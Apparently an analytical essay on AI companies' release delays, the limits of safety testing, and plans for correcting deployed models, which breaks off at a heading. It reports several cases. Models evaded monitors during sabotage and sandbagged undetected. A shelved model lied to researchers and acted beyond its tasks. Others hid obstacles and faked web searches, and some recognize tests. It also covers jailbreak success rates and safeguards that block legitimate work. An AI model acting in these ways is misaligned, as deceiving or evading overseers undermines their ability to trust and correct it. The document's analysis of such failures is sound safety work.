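On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a Critical level of cyber ability in Astra, a model it was still developing. It had reached this conclusion the night before, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company said it would test the model further and slow its development. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that it also paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements.

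Further tests confirmed the rating. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known security flaws into working attacks. Since Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI then built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, a widely used engine for running web code. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, and found and used two flaws that nobody had known about. Working with experts, Astra also built an attack that took control of a computer when a well-protected browser opened a file.

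OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 27 days after its first warning. The release came with several conditions:

- A small group of testers got access for advanced cybersecurity work. Other defenders were to follow through a program called Daybreak Blue.
- OpenAI trained the model to refuse more. On a set of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, it refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one attempt in 12 still got past the model itself, although other filters might have caught it.
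- A monitoring system checked the model's reasoning and actions whenever it used tools, and could stop a task. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the computing cost as significant.

Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards might interrupt customers' legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security. People using ChatGPT might be able to review a flagged action and continue, but a task sent through the API would stop. That gives businesses that rely on such tasks a reason to try a competitor.

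In the same overview, OpenAI disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, a risk the company was accepting. Astra had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to put incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and it sometimes got past the company's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage.

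OpenAI justified releasing Astra anyway by saying that it behaved better than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior. But the monitor could have missed more of Astra's misbehavior. If each model misbehaved in 100 tasks, and the monitor caught GPT-5.6 Sol 80 times and Astra 40 times, the flags would halve even though Astra behaved just as badly. Another test is less open to this objection because it measured what the models did. OpenAI gave them very hard hacking tasks and a tempting chance to break into the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of runs, and Astra never did.

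The simplest race model would not have predicted the delay, because OpenAI's main rival was not slowing down at the time, at least in public. On August 14, Anthropic argued in a 186-page report that its most capable models didn't require a pause if it followed the safeguards set out there. OpenAI announced further pauses four days later. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* noted. (By early September, Anthropic had disclosed that it too had paused some training for several weeks, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*.)

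OpenAI had other reasons to wait. Its rules required stronger safeguards at the Critical level, its agents had just broken into Hugging Face, and several senior safety staff had recently left, including Heidecke. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left if OpenAI hadn't paused. Competition for staff may therefore have slowed the release of Astra. It's impossible to tell by how much, since OpenAI would have needed some of those 27 days for testing anyway.

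### The model OpenAI shelved

OpenAI planned to launch an improved model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. According to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026), the model was supposed to do more complicated work with less human help in ChatGPT and Codex, the company's coding agent. On September 28, OpenAI said it would not go ahead with the launch.

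*OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarizes a Wall Street Journal report that the model had failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond the tasks they gave it. Saachi Jain, who had succeeded Heidecke, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that it had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorized behavior. An agent that keeps trying when something blocks it is more useful, unless the obstacle is a rule it should follow.

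Some news reports called this a delay and others a cancellation. The model was never released, but a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, so customers waited perhaps a month longer for an upgrade. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI reported that the successor did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but that in two it more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work.

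This is the clearest case of a company rejecting a nearly finished product for safety reasons. OpenAI gave up fairly little by doing so, because it had plenty of other new products to sell. It had released GPT-6 Astra at the start of the month and two more models, Sol and Luna, the week before. The announcement also came the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, when a reputation for caution was useful. These circumstances don't mean the safety concerns were a pretext, since a company that cared only about speed could have released the model and patched it later.

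In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative welcomed the decision but wanted independent oversight of how companies make such choices. He also warned that training a model to do better on the tests it failed may not fix the underlying problem.

### What Anthropic delayed in November

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model by at least six weeks. News reports disagreed about what was delayed. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) described a delay to a public release. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) mentioned both release and training. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported a delay to pretraining,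 the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data.

Lotz was right. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes the passage from Amodei's essay, which refers to "the pretraining of our next model" and gives the period as November to January. The confusion arose because Amodei described two other steps as well. Anthropic had done three separate things:

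- It delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the weights better against theft and to improve alignment.
- It paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better classifiers, the filters that detect misuse. Amodei wrote that this had pushed back some launches.
- It limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

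Only the first has a stated length of six weeks. Amodei said no incident had prompted it and that Anthropic would extend it if safety and security hadn't improved enough by January.

He called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used a forecasting model to estimate that the delay would put off dangerous abilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks the estimate is slightly too low. Both claims can be true, because the next model may reach customers six weeks late, which matters when companies compete for sales, while Anthropic's researchers keep finding better methods and lose very little time.

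Lifland expects more from an experimental rule that Anthropic must wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to improve later ones. He estimates that following this rule through the period of fastest progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and that of nearly all office work by about four.

A reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the pause was real, since Anthropic might just have finished pretraining one set of models and already planned to use its computing power for their later training. Outsiders can't rule this out, but the staff transfers would be harder to fake. According to Nolan, Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security and similar work, and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders, from the teams that build its models.

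ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) cites a METR estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, so its safety staff may need more help.

The staff letter was too sweeping if taken literally, since OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed down alone. But their delays lasted weeks, and the gap between leading companies is usually longer than that. Nobody has yet tried a delay long enough for a leading company to fall behind. The signatories may still be right about delays that long, which Lifland thinks are necessary because he believes that making the risk very small would take many years.

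### Whether waiting cost the companies anything

The race models depend on the assumption that a company loses a lot by waiting. The cases so far differ a good deal in how long the company waited and what it could sell in the meantime.

| What the company held back | Time lost | What it could still sell |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first chatbot, 2022 | Summer 2022 to March 2023 | Nothing |
| Two Anthropic models, June 2026 | 19 days | Its older models |
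| GPT-6 Astra | Part of 27 days | GPT-5.6 |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Perhaps a month | GPT-6 Astra, Sol and Luna |
| Anthropic's next model | At least six weeks of pretraining | All its released models |

The first case seems to have involved the largest commercial loss. OpenAI reached the public first, and ChatGPT became the product most people think of when they hear "AI chatbot". But the loss wasn't permanent in every market. Menlo Ventures, an investment firm, estimated that Anthropic's share of the business market for access to language models rose from 12% in 2023 to 32% in mid-2025, while OpenAI's fell from 50% to 25%. (Menlo is a large investor in Anthropic, so its estimates aren't disinterested.) Microsoft moved quickly but gained much less in search than it had hoped. Bing's worldwide share rose by less than one percentage point between its relaunch and the end of 2023, according to the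 web-traffic firm StatCounter.

These comparisons can't isolate the effect of timing. Anthropic did well with businesses largely because programmers liked its models, and it might have done even better with an earlier start. The June withdrawal comes closer to a fair test because the government, not Anthropic, picked the dates. There seem to be no public figures on how many customers left during those 19 days, but Anthropic's successful stock market listing in November suggests that the damage wasn't severe.

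Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue, or much of its lead, to do what it thought right. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, only partly agrees. He thinks Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has little choice.

Six weeks of sales is a rough upper limit on what the latest delay could cost Anthropic. Reuters' *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026) put the company's value at about 40 times its sales over the previous year, which implies sales of $30 billion to $40 billion, depending on which of two measures of its value one uses. At that rate, six weeks of sales would be roughly $4 billion, or somewhat more if sales have been growing. The delay should cost far less than that at first, because Anthropic is still selling its existing models. Any loss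 will come later, if the next model arrives late and customers have gone elsewhere by then.

### A 16% rise in one day

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, closing at $106.45, ABC News reported. The rise might suggest that the market rewards caution.

But the shares had been trading for only seven days, and they moved a lot with or without news about safety. On the second day they were down about 10%, close to the offer price of $83 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic stock teeters close to IPO price in second day of trading*). On November 27, the last trading day before Amodei's essay, they rose 10.98% (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday*). Since the shares could gain 11% without an announcement of this kind, a 16% gain with one isn't strong evidence that the announcement caused it.

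Other things may also have raised Anthropic's shares on the day of the essay. The Nasdaq index rose 1.45% (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher*, 2026), which explains a little of the gain. Reuters cited an estimate that index funds might buy up to 30% of the shares by the end of the year, so some investors may have been buying ahead of them. Rumors over the weekend that Anthropic had used AI to find ways of breaking encryption could also have made its technology look more valuable. The essay was already out when the market opened, but the shares were up only about 7% at that point, according to Nolan, and more than half of the gain came later in the day.

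The gain was also far too large to be explained by six weeks of sales. It added roughly $200 billion to Anthropic's market value, about 50 times the estimated $4 billion in sales over that period. If investors were reacting to the essay at all, they may have decided that stricter regulation was less likely, or that Anthropic must be well ahead if it could wait. If the second explanation is right, a company that was behind could not expect the same reward for caution.

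Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value on February 8, 2023, after people noticed a factual error in an advertisement for Bard. The shares had more than recovered by May, so that day's loss alone would misleadingly suggest that the market punished haste.

The share price is still some evidence. If investors had thought a six-week delay would ruin Anthropic's position, the shares would probably have fallen, regardless of the rumors. But investors care about what the company will earn, so even a perfect measure of their opinion would leave out the harm a release might do to people outside the company.

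### The decisions outsiders don't see

A more basic problem in all these cases is that companies choose most of what outsiders learn about them. A company that holds back a model can expect credit from regulators, the public and its own staff. It has much less reason to announce that it released a model despite its experts' doubts. OpenAI's disclosure that Astra was harder to monitor is a welcome exception. The public learned about the shorter testing times of 2025 because people talked to a newspaper.

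The number of delays a company announces is weak evidence of its caution unless we also know how many close decisions it faced. A company that announced three delays in a year might have faced four such decisions and chosen caution in most of them, or it might have faced 30 and released 27 models or updates despite serious doubts. The public record would look the same in both cases unless one of the 27 went visibly wrong.

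The size of the risk can be unclear even in a well-publicized case. After OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, Andrea Baronchelli, a complexity scientist at City St George's, University of London, compared releasing such a model to selling a car whose brakes sometimes fail. But he told the Science Media Centre that the published information didn't show how likely this model was to cause harm.

*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (Axios, November 2026) reported that many employees at the two companies no longer thought their strongest internal models could be released safely. These models were far more powerful than the companies' public ones and had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some employees thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted training to stop. The article didn't say how many employees were worried, and the most worried may be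 the most willing to talk to a reporter, but they have seen test results that the public hasn't.

If these employees are right, the companies are showing real restraint in what they release to the public but still taking a risk by using the models internally. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. Keeping it internal could also be good business, if Patel is right that the leading company gains more by using its best model to build the next one than by selling it. Outsiders can't tell whether a company withheld a model because it is dangerous or because it is useful. The evaluators now working inside both companies could help distinguish these reasons if they see the close decisions and the companies let them publish a count.

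## Why testing before release understates the risk

The evaluators now working inside OpenAI and Anthropic may see decisions that outsiders can't, but they still have to rely largely on tests. A company could test carefully, publish every result and still underestimate the risk. Most of the reasons don't involve dishonesty, although a company in a hurry has little incentive to address them.

### What 10,000 clean tests can rule out

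Suppose a company runs 10,000 independent tests of a model and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^10,000, which is 5% when p is about 3 in 10,000. So at the usual 95% confidence level, the company can't rule out a failure rate that high. At 100 million conversations a day, that would mean about 30,000 failures daily.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After n clean tests, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember the rule when a new operation had not yet gone badly wrong. The AI company would need 300 million clean tests to bring the limit down to one failure a day.

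*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using the limit as a best guess can lead to bad decisions. If the company starts by assuming that every failure rate is equally likely, its average estimate after the tests is about 1 in 10,000, or 10,000 failures a day. Another standard starting assumption gives half that. Good data from an earlier model would be a better starting point than either.

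The rule also assumes that each test is a separate random draw from real use and that the graders catch every failure. Neither is realistic. If the 10,000 tests are really 100 scenarios with 100 rewordings each, and the rewordings always give the same result, the company has only 100 independent tests. The limit is then about 3%, or 3 million failures a day. If the graders notice only half the failures, the limit doubles. (The error can also go the other way. Testers often choose prompts that they expect to cause trouble, so ordinary users may see fewer failures than the tests suggest.)

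A company can learn more from each prompt by running it many times. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability p that a prompt would produce a dangerous answer, even for prompts that a model nearly always refused. They converted each probability into a score, −log(−log p), and found that the highest scores rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of prompts. By extending the line from the ten riskiest prompts in a small test, they could predict how risky the worst prompt in a much larger set would be.

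Researchers used between 100 and 1,000 prompts to predict results for up to 90,000 prompts. Their forecasts came within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time and were too low 34% of the time. That margin is wide, but a company can learn more from such a forecast than from seeing no failures in testing. The method assumes that real prompts resemble the test prompts.

### Attackers who keep trying

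An attacker who fails can try again. If a trick works once in 1,000 attempts, someone who tries it 1,000 times has a 63% chance of success, and 5,000 attempts raise the chance above 99%. These chances are for independent attempts, whereas real attackers learn from their failures. But a developer that watches for repeated attempts can block the account.

In December 2025 the UK government published results from its AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models. AISI's testers found ways around the safeguards of every system they examined. But the time they needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way of getting past a model's safety rules, rose roughly 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours.

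Having to spend several hours on an attack is enough to put off a casual user but not a group willing to spend a week. The testers have to stop when the company releases the model, but attackers can keep trying for as long as it is available, and anyone who finds a working method can share it.

### The same model with better tools

Testers can also understate a model's abilities by failing to bring them out. How much they bring out depends partly on how much computing they let the model use. They usually measure this in tokens, the short pieces of text a model reads and writes, and stop the model when it reaches a limit.

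AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports how long a cybersecurity task models could complete 80% of the time at different token limits, measured by the hours a skilled person would need. For the best models, raising the limit from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million increased this from about 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour figure is partly an extrapolation, because the longest task in the set takes 12 hours. In a simulated attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, no model finished with fewer than 30 million tokens.

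Longer tasks take more tokens, so a low token limit cuts off the longest tasks first, and those may be the ones that matter most for safety. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested up to 12 models on seven sets of tasks and found that newer models usually scored higher with large token budgets. A fixed limit can therefore hide more of each new model's ability. On a set of medical questions, though, every model stopped improving within the usual budget.

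Some gains need hardly any extra computing. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) describes a test in which models work out the rules of unfamiliar puzzle games. GPT-5.6 Sol, already released by then, scored 13.3% on the public games with the official software. That software deleted the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of the history when it grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized the old history, the same model scored 38.3% and wrote about a sixth as much text.

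Outsiders can find such gains too. TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025) reports that the small company Poetiq scored 54% on an earlier puzzle test, ARC-AGI-2, beating the previous best of 45% at less than half the cost per problem. The method isn't limited to harmless tasks like puzzles, and people can keep building better tools around a model for as long as they have access to it.

A released model can become more capable when someone builds a better "scaffold", the software around the model, such as its tools and memory. The company may not notice, because new reviews mostly follow further training. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) makes this criticism of the rules at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These companies test with strong scaffolds before release, but a better one that appears six months later doesn't necessarily lead to a new review. OpenAI's policy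 of treating test results as a lower bound helps only if the company also decides how far above that bound the true ability might be.

### Users who behave differently from the tests

Even a thorough test of a model may reveal little about what happens when people use it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical problems and asked them what might be wrong and where to seek help. Some could consult one of three AI models, and the others could use whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

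Given the full descriptions directly, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, which was worse than the group that didn't use them. In 16 of 30 conversations the researchers examined closely, the person's first message left out important information. Two people described a dangerous kind of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. The model told one to get emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

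Neither medical exam questions nor AI-simulated patients, the usual substitutes for human testers, would have predicted this. The models did well on the exam questions. When the researchers replaced the participants with simulated patients, the scores were higher and matched the human results only weakly. The three models were already old when the study came out, so the gap may be smaller now.

The same finding means that tests can either understate or overstate a model's risk. A model may mislead worried patients even though it gave sound advice in a test, and it may be less useful to an incompetent criminal than its score for dangerous advice suggests.

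Real use can also differ from the tests in how long tasks last. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model that could work alone for very long periods. Staff saw unwanted behavior that the existing tests had missed, and OpenAI paused access. Earlier models had usually stopped when something blocked them, but this one often kept trying. Sometimes each step looked acceptable but the whole sequence was a problem, which a check on single actions could miss. OpenAI turned the failures into new tests and later restored limited access.

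### Harms that build over weeks

Emotional dependence on a chatbot is hard to test for because no single reply causes it. A warm, attentive answer to a lonely person may be right, but hundreds of such answers over several months might leave that person with fewer friends.

Many tests look at one reply at a time. In *Therapeutic Functions in Large Language Model Responses to Emotional Disclosures*, for example, three AI models wrote messages from imaginary people in distress, and the same three models then answered them. Each conversation was a single exchange, and none involved self-harm or psychosis. The study lists these as limitations. Such a test can show whether a reply is kind or sensible, but not how a user will be doing after a couple of months of talking to the chatbot.

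A proper test would need a comparison group, several weeks or months, and a large number of real people. If one user in 1,000 became seriously dependent within two months, a trial with 500 users would have a 61% chance of seeing no cases. Among 100 million users, the same rate would mean 100,000 people. The model might also be out of date before the trial ended. GPT-6 Astra, for example, had a successor within three months.

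In its governance framework, OpenAI says many risks from manipulation are best handled by measures such as monitoring after release, rather than by tests before it. This is probably realistic, but it means users face the harm while the company learns how large it is.

### When the model changes after the tests

In December 2024, ARC Prize, the organization behind the two puzzle tests, published high scores for an early version of OpenAI's o3. When OpenAI released o3 the following April, it confirmed that the model differed from the version tested, according to an update to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). The change did not necessarily make o3 more dangerous, but the published scores came from a version that was never released to the public.

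Developers also keep adjusting models after release. OpenAI's rules call for a new review after a major change, but the company decides which changes are major. In 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter its users, then withdrew it. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues found that many kinds of misbehavior varied more during one OpenAI model's time in use than between that model and the next. They can't tell how much of this variation came from adjustments to the model's standing instructions and how much from changes in what people asked.

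### Models that recognize a test

A safety test is less useful if the model recognizes it as a test and behaves better as a result. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether records of its own work came from tests or real use. It labeled 98.9–100% of the records from ordinary tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. It seems to have recognized most of the tests from obvious clues such as exam-style questions.

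The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognize a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) summarizes two findings on open-weight models. One group found that mentioning a test in their reasoning made little difference to how the models behaved, and another found that it made one model refuse more often. According to *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, models may also comply with harmful requests more readily if they think nothing real is at stake. In that case the test would overstate the danger.

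*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, describes more worrying results for Claude Sonnet 4.5. When researchers suppressed some of the internal signals linked to suspicion that a situation was fake, the model misbehaved more and was less likely to mention being tested. Interfering with a model's internals can have side effects, so the results aren't conclusive. Still, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to judge a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognize the test.

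### What outside testers can see

Outside testers face all these problems with less time and worse access. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, from July 2026, reports that some now get days with a model instead of weeks. Several groups often share one connection with a usage cap. The cap makes weak elicitation more likely, because a tester who hits it can't give the model the tens of millions of tokens that AISI found necessary for the hardest tasks.

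Good tests are also expensive. The head of EquiStamp, a testing company, told Axios that a customer wanted a test built from serious, unpublished software flaws. Each flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, so a set of 20 would cost $1 million to $2 million. Other bidders for these flaws include the Russian and North Korean governments.

Developers mostly give testers access voluntarily, so testers have a reason not to offend them. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that "you have to stay on their good side". He thinks this dependence is why testing periods are short and access is limited.

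Outside testers also rarely see how people use the models, because user conversations are private. OpenAI acknowledges that, as a result, often only the company that built the model has access to the most informative evidence. METR wants companies to forecast a model's dangerous abilities before training it, and to test for them before staff start using it widely. Earlier tests would also give outsiders more time before a launch.

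### Honest error and convenient error

Most of these problems would remain even if a company had no rivals. Nobody knows how to bring out everything a model can do, and a well-intentioned company still can't run a two-month trial in two weeks. But companies choose which errors to look for, and their interests affect that choice.

OpenAI investigated its puzzle scores because they seemed too low for a model that had solved open problems in mathematics. It found the cause and tripled the score. If a model did surprisingly badly on a test of dangerous ability, anyone hoping to release it would welcome the low score and have less reason to look for a mistake. Errors that understate the risk could therefore build up even if the staff were honest.

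The deadline has a similar effect. The company that wants to launch a product usually decides when testing ends. If time runs out while the model's scores are still rising, a shorter deadline produces a lower estimate of the model's ability. AISI is working on a better stopping rule, a "minimum informative budget", under which testers would check that extra computing no longer lets the model solve harder tasks. A company could commit to such a rule before it knew the launch date.

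OpenAI usually assumes the worst when it can't rule out a danger, but this helps only with harms it tests for. For any other harm, the release goes ahead unless somebody can prove danger.

An untested risk can drop out of the calculation. Suppose a release has benefits worth 5 in some common unit and could cause four kinds of harm. The company estimates two of them at 2 and 1 and has no figures for the others. If it adds up only the figures it has, the total harm is 3 and the release looks worthwhile. If the unmeasured harms are together about as large as the measured ones, the total is 6 and the release is a mistake. The company might not know the true total, but leaving a harm out counts it as zero, which is usually the least plausible guess for a harm it took seriously enough to list.

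Outsiders can't infer a company's motives from one bad estimate. They could learn more if companies published numerical predictions before each release and scored them afterward. Jones and colleagues point out that an unbiased method should produce estimates that are too low about half the time. If a company's estimates were too low nine times out of ten, its process would be flawed, whatever the reason.

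### Forecasters have mostly expected too little

Companies also have to predict what their next models will be able to do, because safeguards take time to build. In October 2026 Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters, who have excellent records on other subjects, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

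Todd was among those who guessed too low. He predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September.

AISI also underestimated how quickly AI was improving at cybersecurity. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of task models could handle was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had cut this to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The revision raised the implied growth over a year from about threefold to about sixfold. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did significantly better than even the faster trend, though AISI couldn't yet say whether they were a one-time jump.

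These forecasts cover models' abilities and, in Todd's case, revenue. People who underestimate how fast models improve may still overestimate how much damage the models will do.

### Risks that turned out smaller

Some feared harms, such as the misuse of GPT-2, have been slow to appear. AISI's first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, examined whether models deliberately underperform on tests or copy themselves to other computers. *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control* (2026), a summary by the law firm CMS, reports that models could underperform when testers told them to, but that AISI had no evidence yet of models trying to underperform or copy themselves without being told to.

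Some testing methods also overstate the danger on purpose. OpenAI tests a version of each model that almost never refuses, while the public gets one with safeguards. A result that takes 50 million tokens shows what a well-funded attacker might do, but McFadyen and colleagues note that results at low budgets are a better guide to what people with few resources could do. A company that treats every model it is unsure about as dangerous will also sometimes overstate the risk.

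When tests overstate the risk, the mistake gets little attention. If tests got the risk about right in 35 of 50 releases, overstated it in 10 and understated it in 5, the public would hear mostly about the 5 where the risk was understated, because those led to accidents. Someone who studied only the accidents would conclude that tests always understate the risk, although in this example they overstate it twice as often.

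It is also hard to prove that a warning was wrong, because the precautions may have prevented the harm, as they may have with GPT-2. So nobody has a reliable count of how often tests overstate or understate risk. The case that they understate it is strongest for hidden abilities and rare failures, where the main causes of error lead to underestimates. It is weaker for predictions about what people will do with a model, as the medical study shows.

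### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has tried to narrow the gap by testing new models on real conversations. Its researchers take recent ChatGPT conversations, remove identifying details, delete the old model's last reply, and have the new model write another. An AI grader then checks each reply for 20 kinds of misbehavior. After release, the researchers run the same checks on real use and compare the rates. Williams and colleagues did this with about 1.3 million conversations from four models, covering August 2025 to March 2026.

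OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports 13 cases in which the rate of some misbehavior changed by at least half. Simulating deployment correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, compared with 7 for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. Its predictions of the rate itself were typically off by a factor of 1.5, so a prediction of 10 failures per 100,000 messages would typically mean a true rate of about 7 or 15.

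The worst error was for "calculator hacking", OpenAI's term for a model using its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would do this 1.7 times per 100,000 replies, but the true figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of the large errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, which they expect to be able to fix.

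They also compared their predictions for GPT-5.4 with the simplest possible forecast, that each problem would stay as common as it was with the previous model. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 problems but no better overall. It did well mainly when something had changed a lot, which is when a company most needs a warning. (OpenAI describes these predictions as registered in advance. The researchers did fix them before looking at the results, but they had updated the method after GPT-5.4's release.)

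The replayed conversations were much harder to recognize as tests. GPT-5.2 labeled 5.1% of them as tests, almost the same rate as for real conversations. Replaying the work of coding agents is more difficult because each action changes files and other systems, and running an untested model on the real ones could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. The researchers therefore had another AI model imitate the systems' responses. When that model had enough information about the original setting, an AI judge could barely tell the imitations from real sessions.

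Outsiders can use a less accurate version based on WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. Its average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for the version using OpenAI's own recent data.

The simulation covers only one reply at a time, so it can't detect dependence that builds over weeks. It also replays what people asked older models, but users may ask a more capable model for new things. OpenAI says it can't measure behavior rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages, which could still mean 500 cases a day if users send 100 million messages daily. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of turning up in a million replays. Companies still need testers who deliberately try to cause catastrophic failures that rare.

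## Plans and legal duties for responding to an incident

Testing will miss some dangers, so a company needs to decide before a release what it will do if one appears afterward. O'Brien, Ee and Williams, researchers at a think tank called the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, worked out such responses in detail in *Deployment corrections* (2023). Most public writing on AI safety at the time dealt with checks before release. The paper borrows its structure from cybersecurity, where companies plan on the assumption that some attacks will succeed.

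### Five ways to restrict a model

A deployment correction can be much milder than switching a model off. O'Brien and colleagues list five kinds. The examples below are theirs, and the weaknesses follow from how each correction works.

| Correction | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Limit users | Block certain accounts, or admit only approved customers | A blocked attacker can open another account |
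| Limit frequency | Cap the number of answers per hour | One dangerous answer may be enough |
| Limit features | Filter answers, or shorten the text the model can take in | Honest users lose the feature too |
| Limit uses | Prohibit high-stakes applications | The company has to notice violations |
| Shut down | Withdraw the model, or even destroy it | Every customer loses the service |

The right response depends on the danger. Filters suit dangerous biological designs, because a single answer could do the damage. Limits on how often a model can be used suit mass-produced misinformation, which does harm through its volume. O'Brien and colleagues want companies to have the whole range available because a company that can only shut its model down will hesitate to do so.

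### One incident from start to finish

They divide the work into four stages: preparation, monitoring, execution and follow-up. One of their invented cases shows how these fit together.

Company A has sold access to its model safely for a long time. At users' request, it raises the number of prompts they can send per hour. This turns out to make a certain kind of AI agent practical for the first time, because such agents used to hit the limit within minutes. Start-ups build products on them. Then journalists discover that a political group has been using the agents to destabilize a small country's government. Other agents, whose operators are unknown, have been stealing trade secrets about American computer chips.

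Before any of this happened, Company A wrote a plan for what to do if users extended a model's abilities in a dangerous way, decided who could act on the plan, and listed customers, such as emergency services, that must not lose access.

In the monitoring stage, the company's security team sees the story in the press and reports it to the head of information security. The team then examines the company's own data and decides to restore the old limit. In the execution stage, the company applies the limit to everyone except the listed customers, explains it by email, and helps other safety-critical customers switch to a backup system. It also informs the government and other AI companies. During several months of follow-up, the company identifies the attackers, adds restrictions and tracking to prevent a repeat, and then lifts the limit.

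Suppose Company A had raised the cap from 100 prompts an hour per account to 1,000, and the attackers have 50 accounts. Restoring the old cap cuts them from 50,000 prompts an hour to 5,000, and they would need 500 accounts to regain their old rate. That slows them down and gives the company more accounts to catch. But every honest start-up that builds on these agents also loses 90% of its capacity for months.

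The case also shows that a good plan can start late. Company A learned of the problem from journalists after the harm had begun. It had treated raising the cap as a customer-service decision, although the higher cap changed what people could do with the model as much as a new version might have.

### OpenAI's response plan

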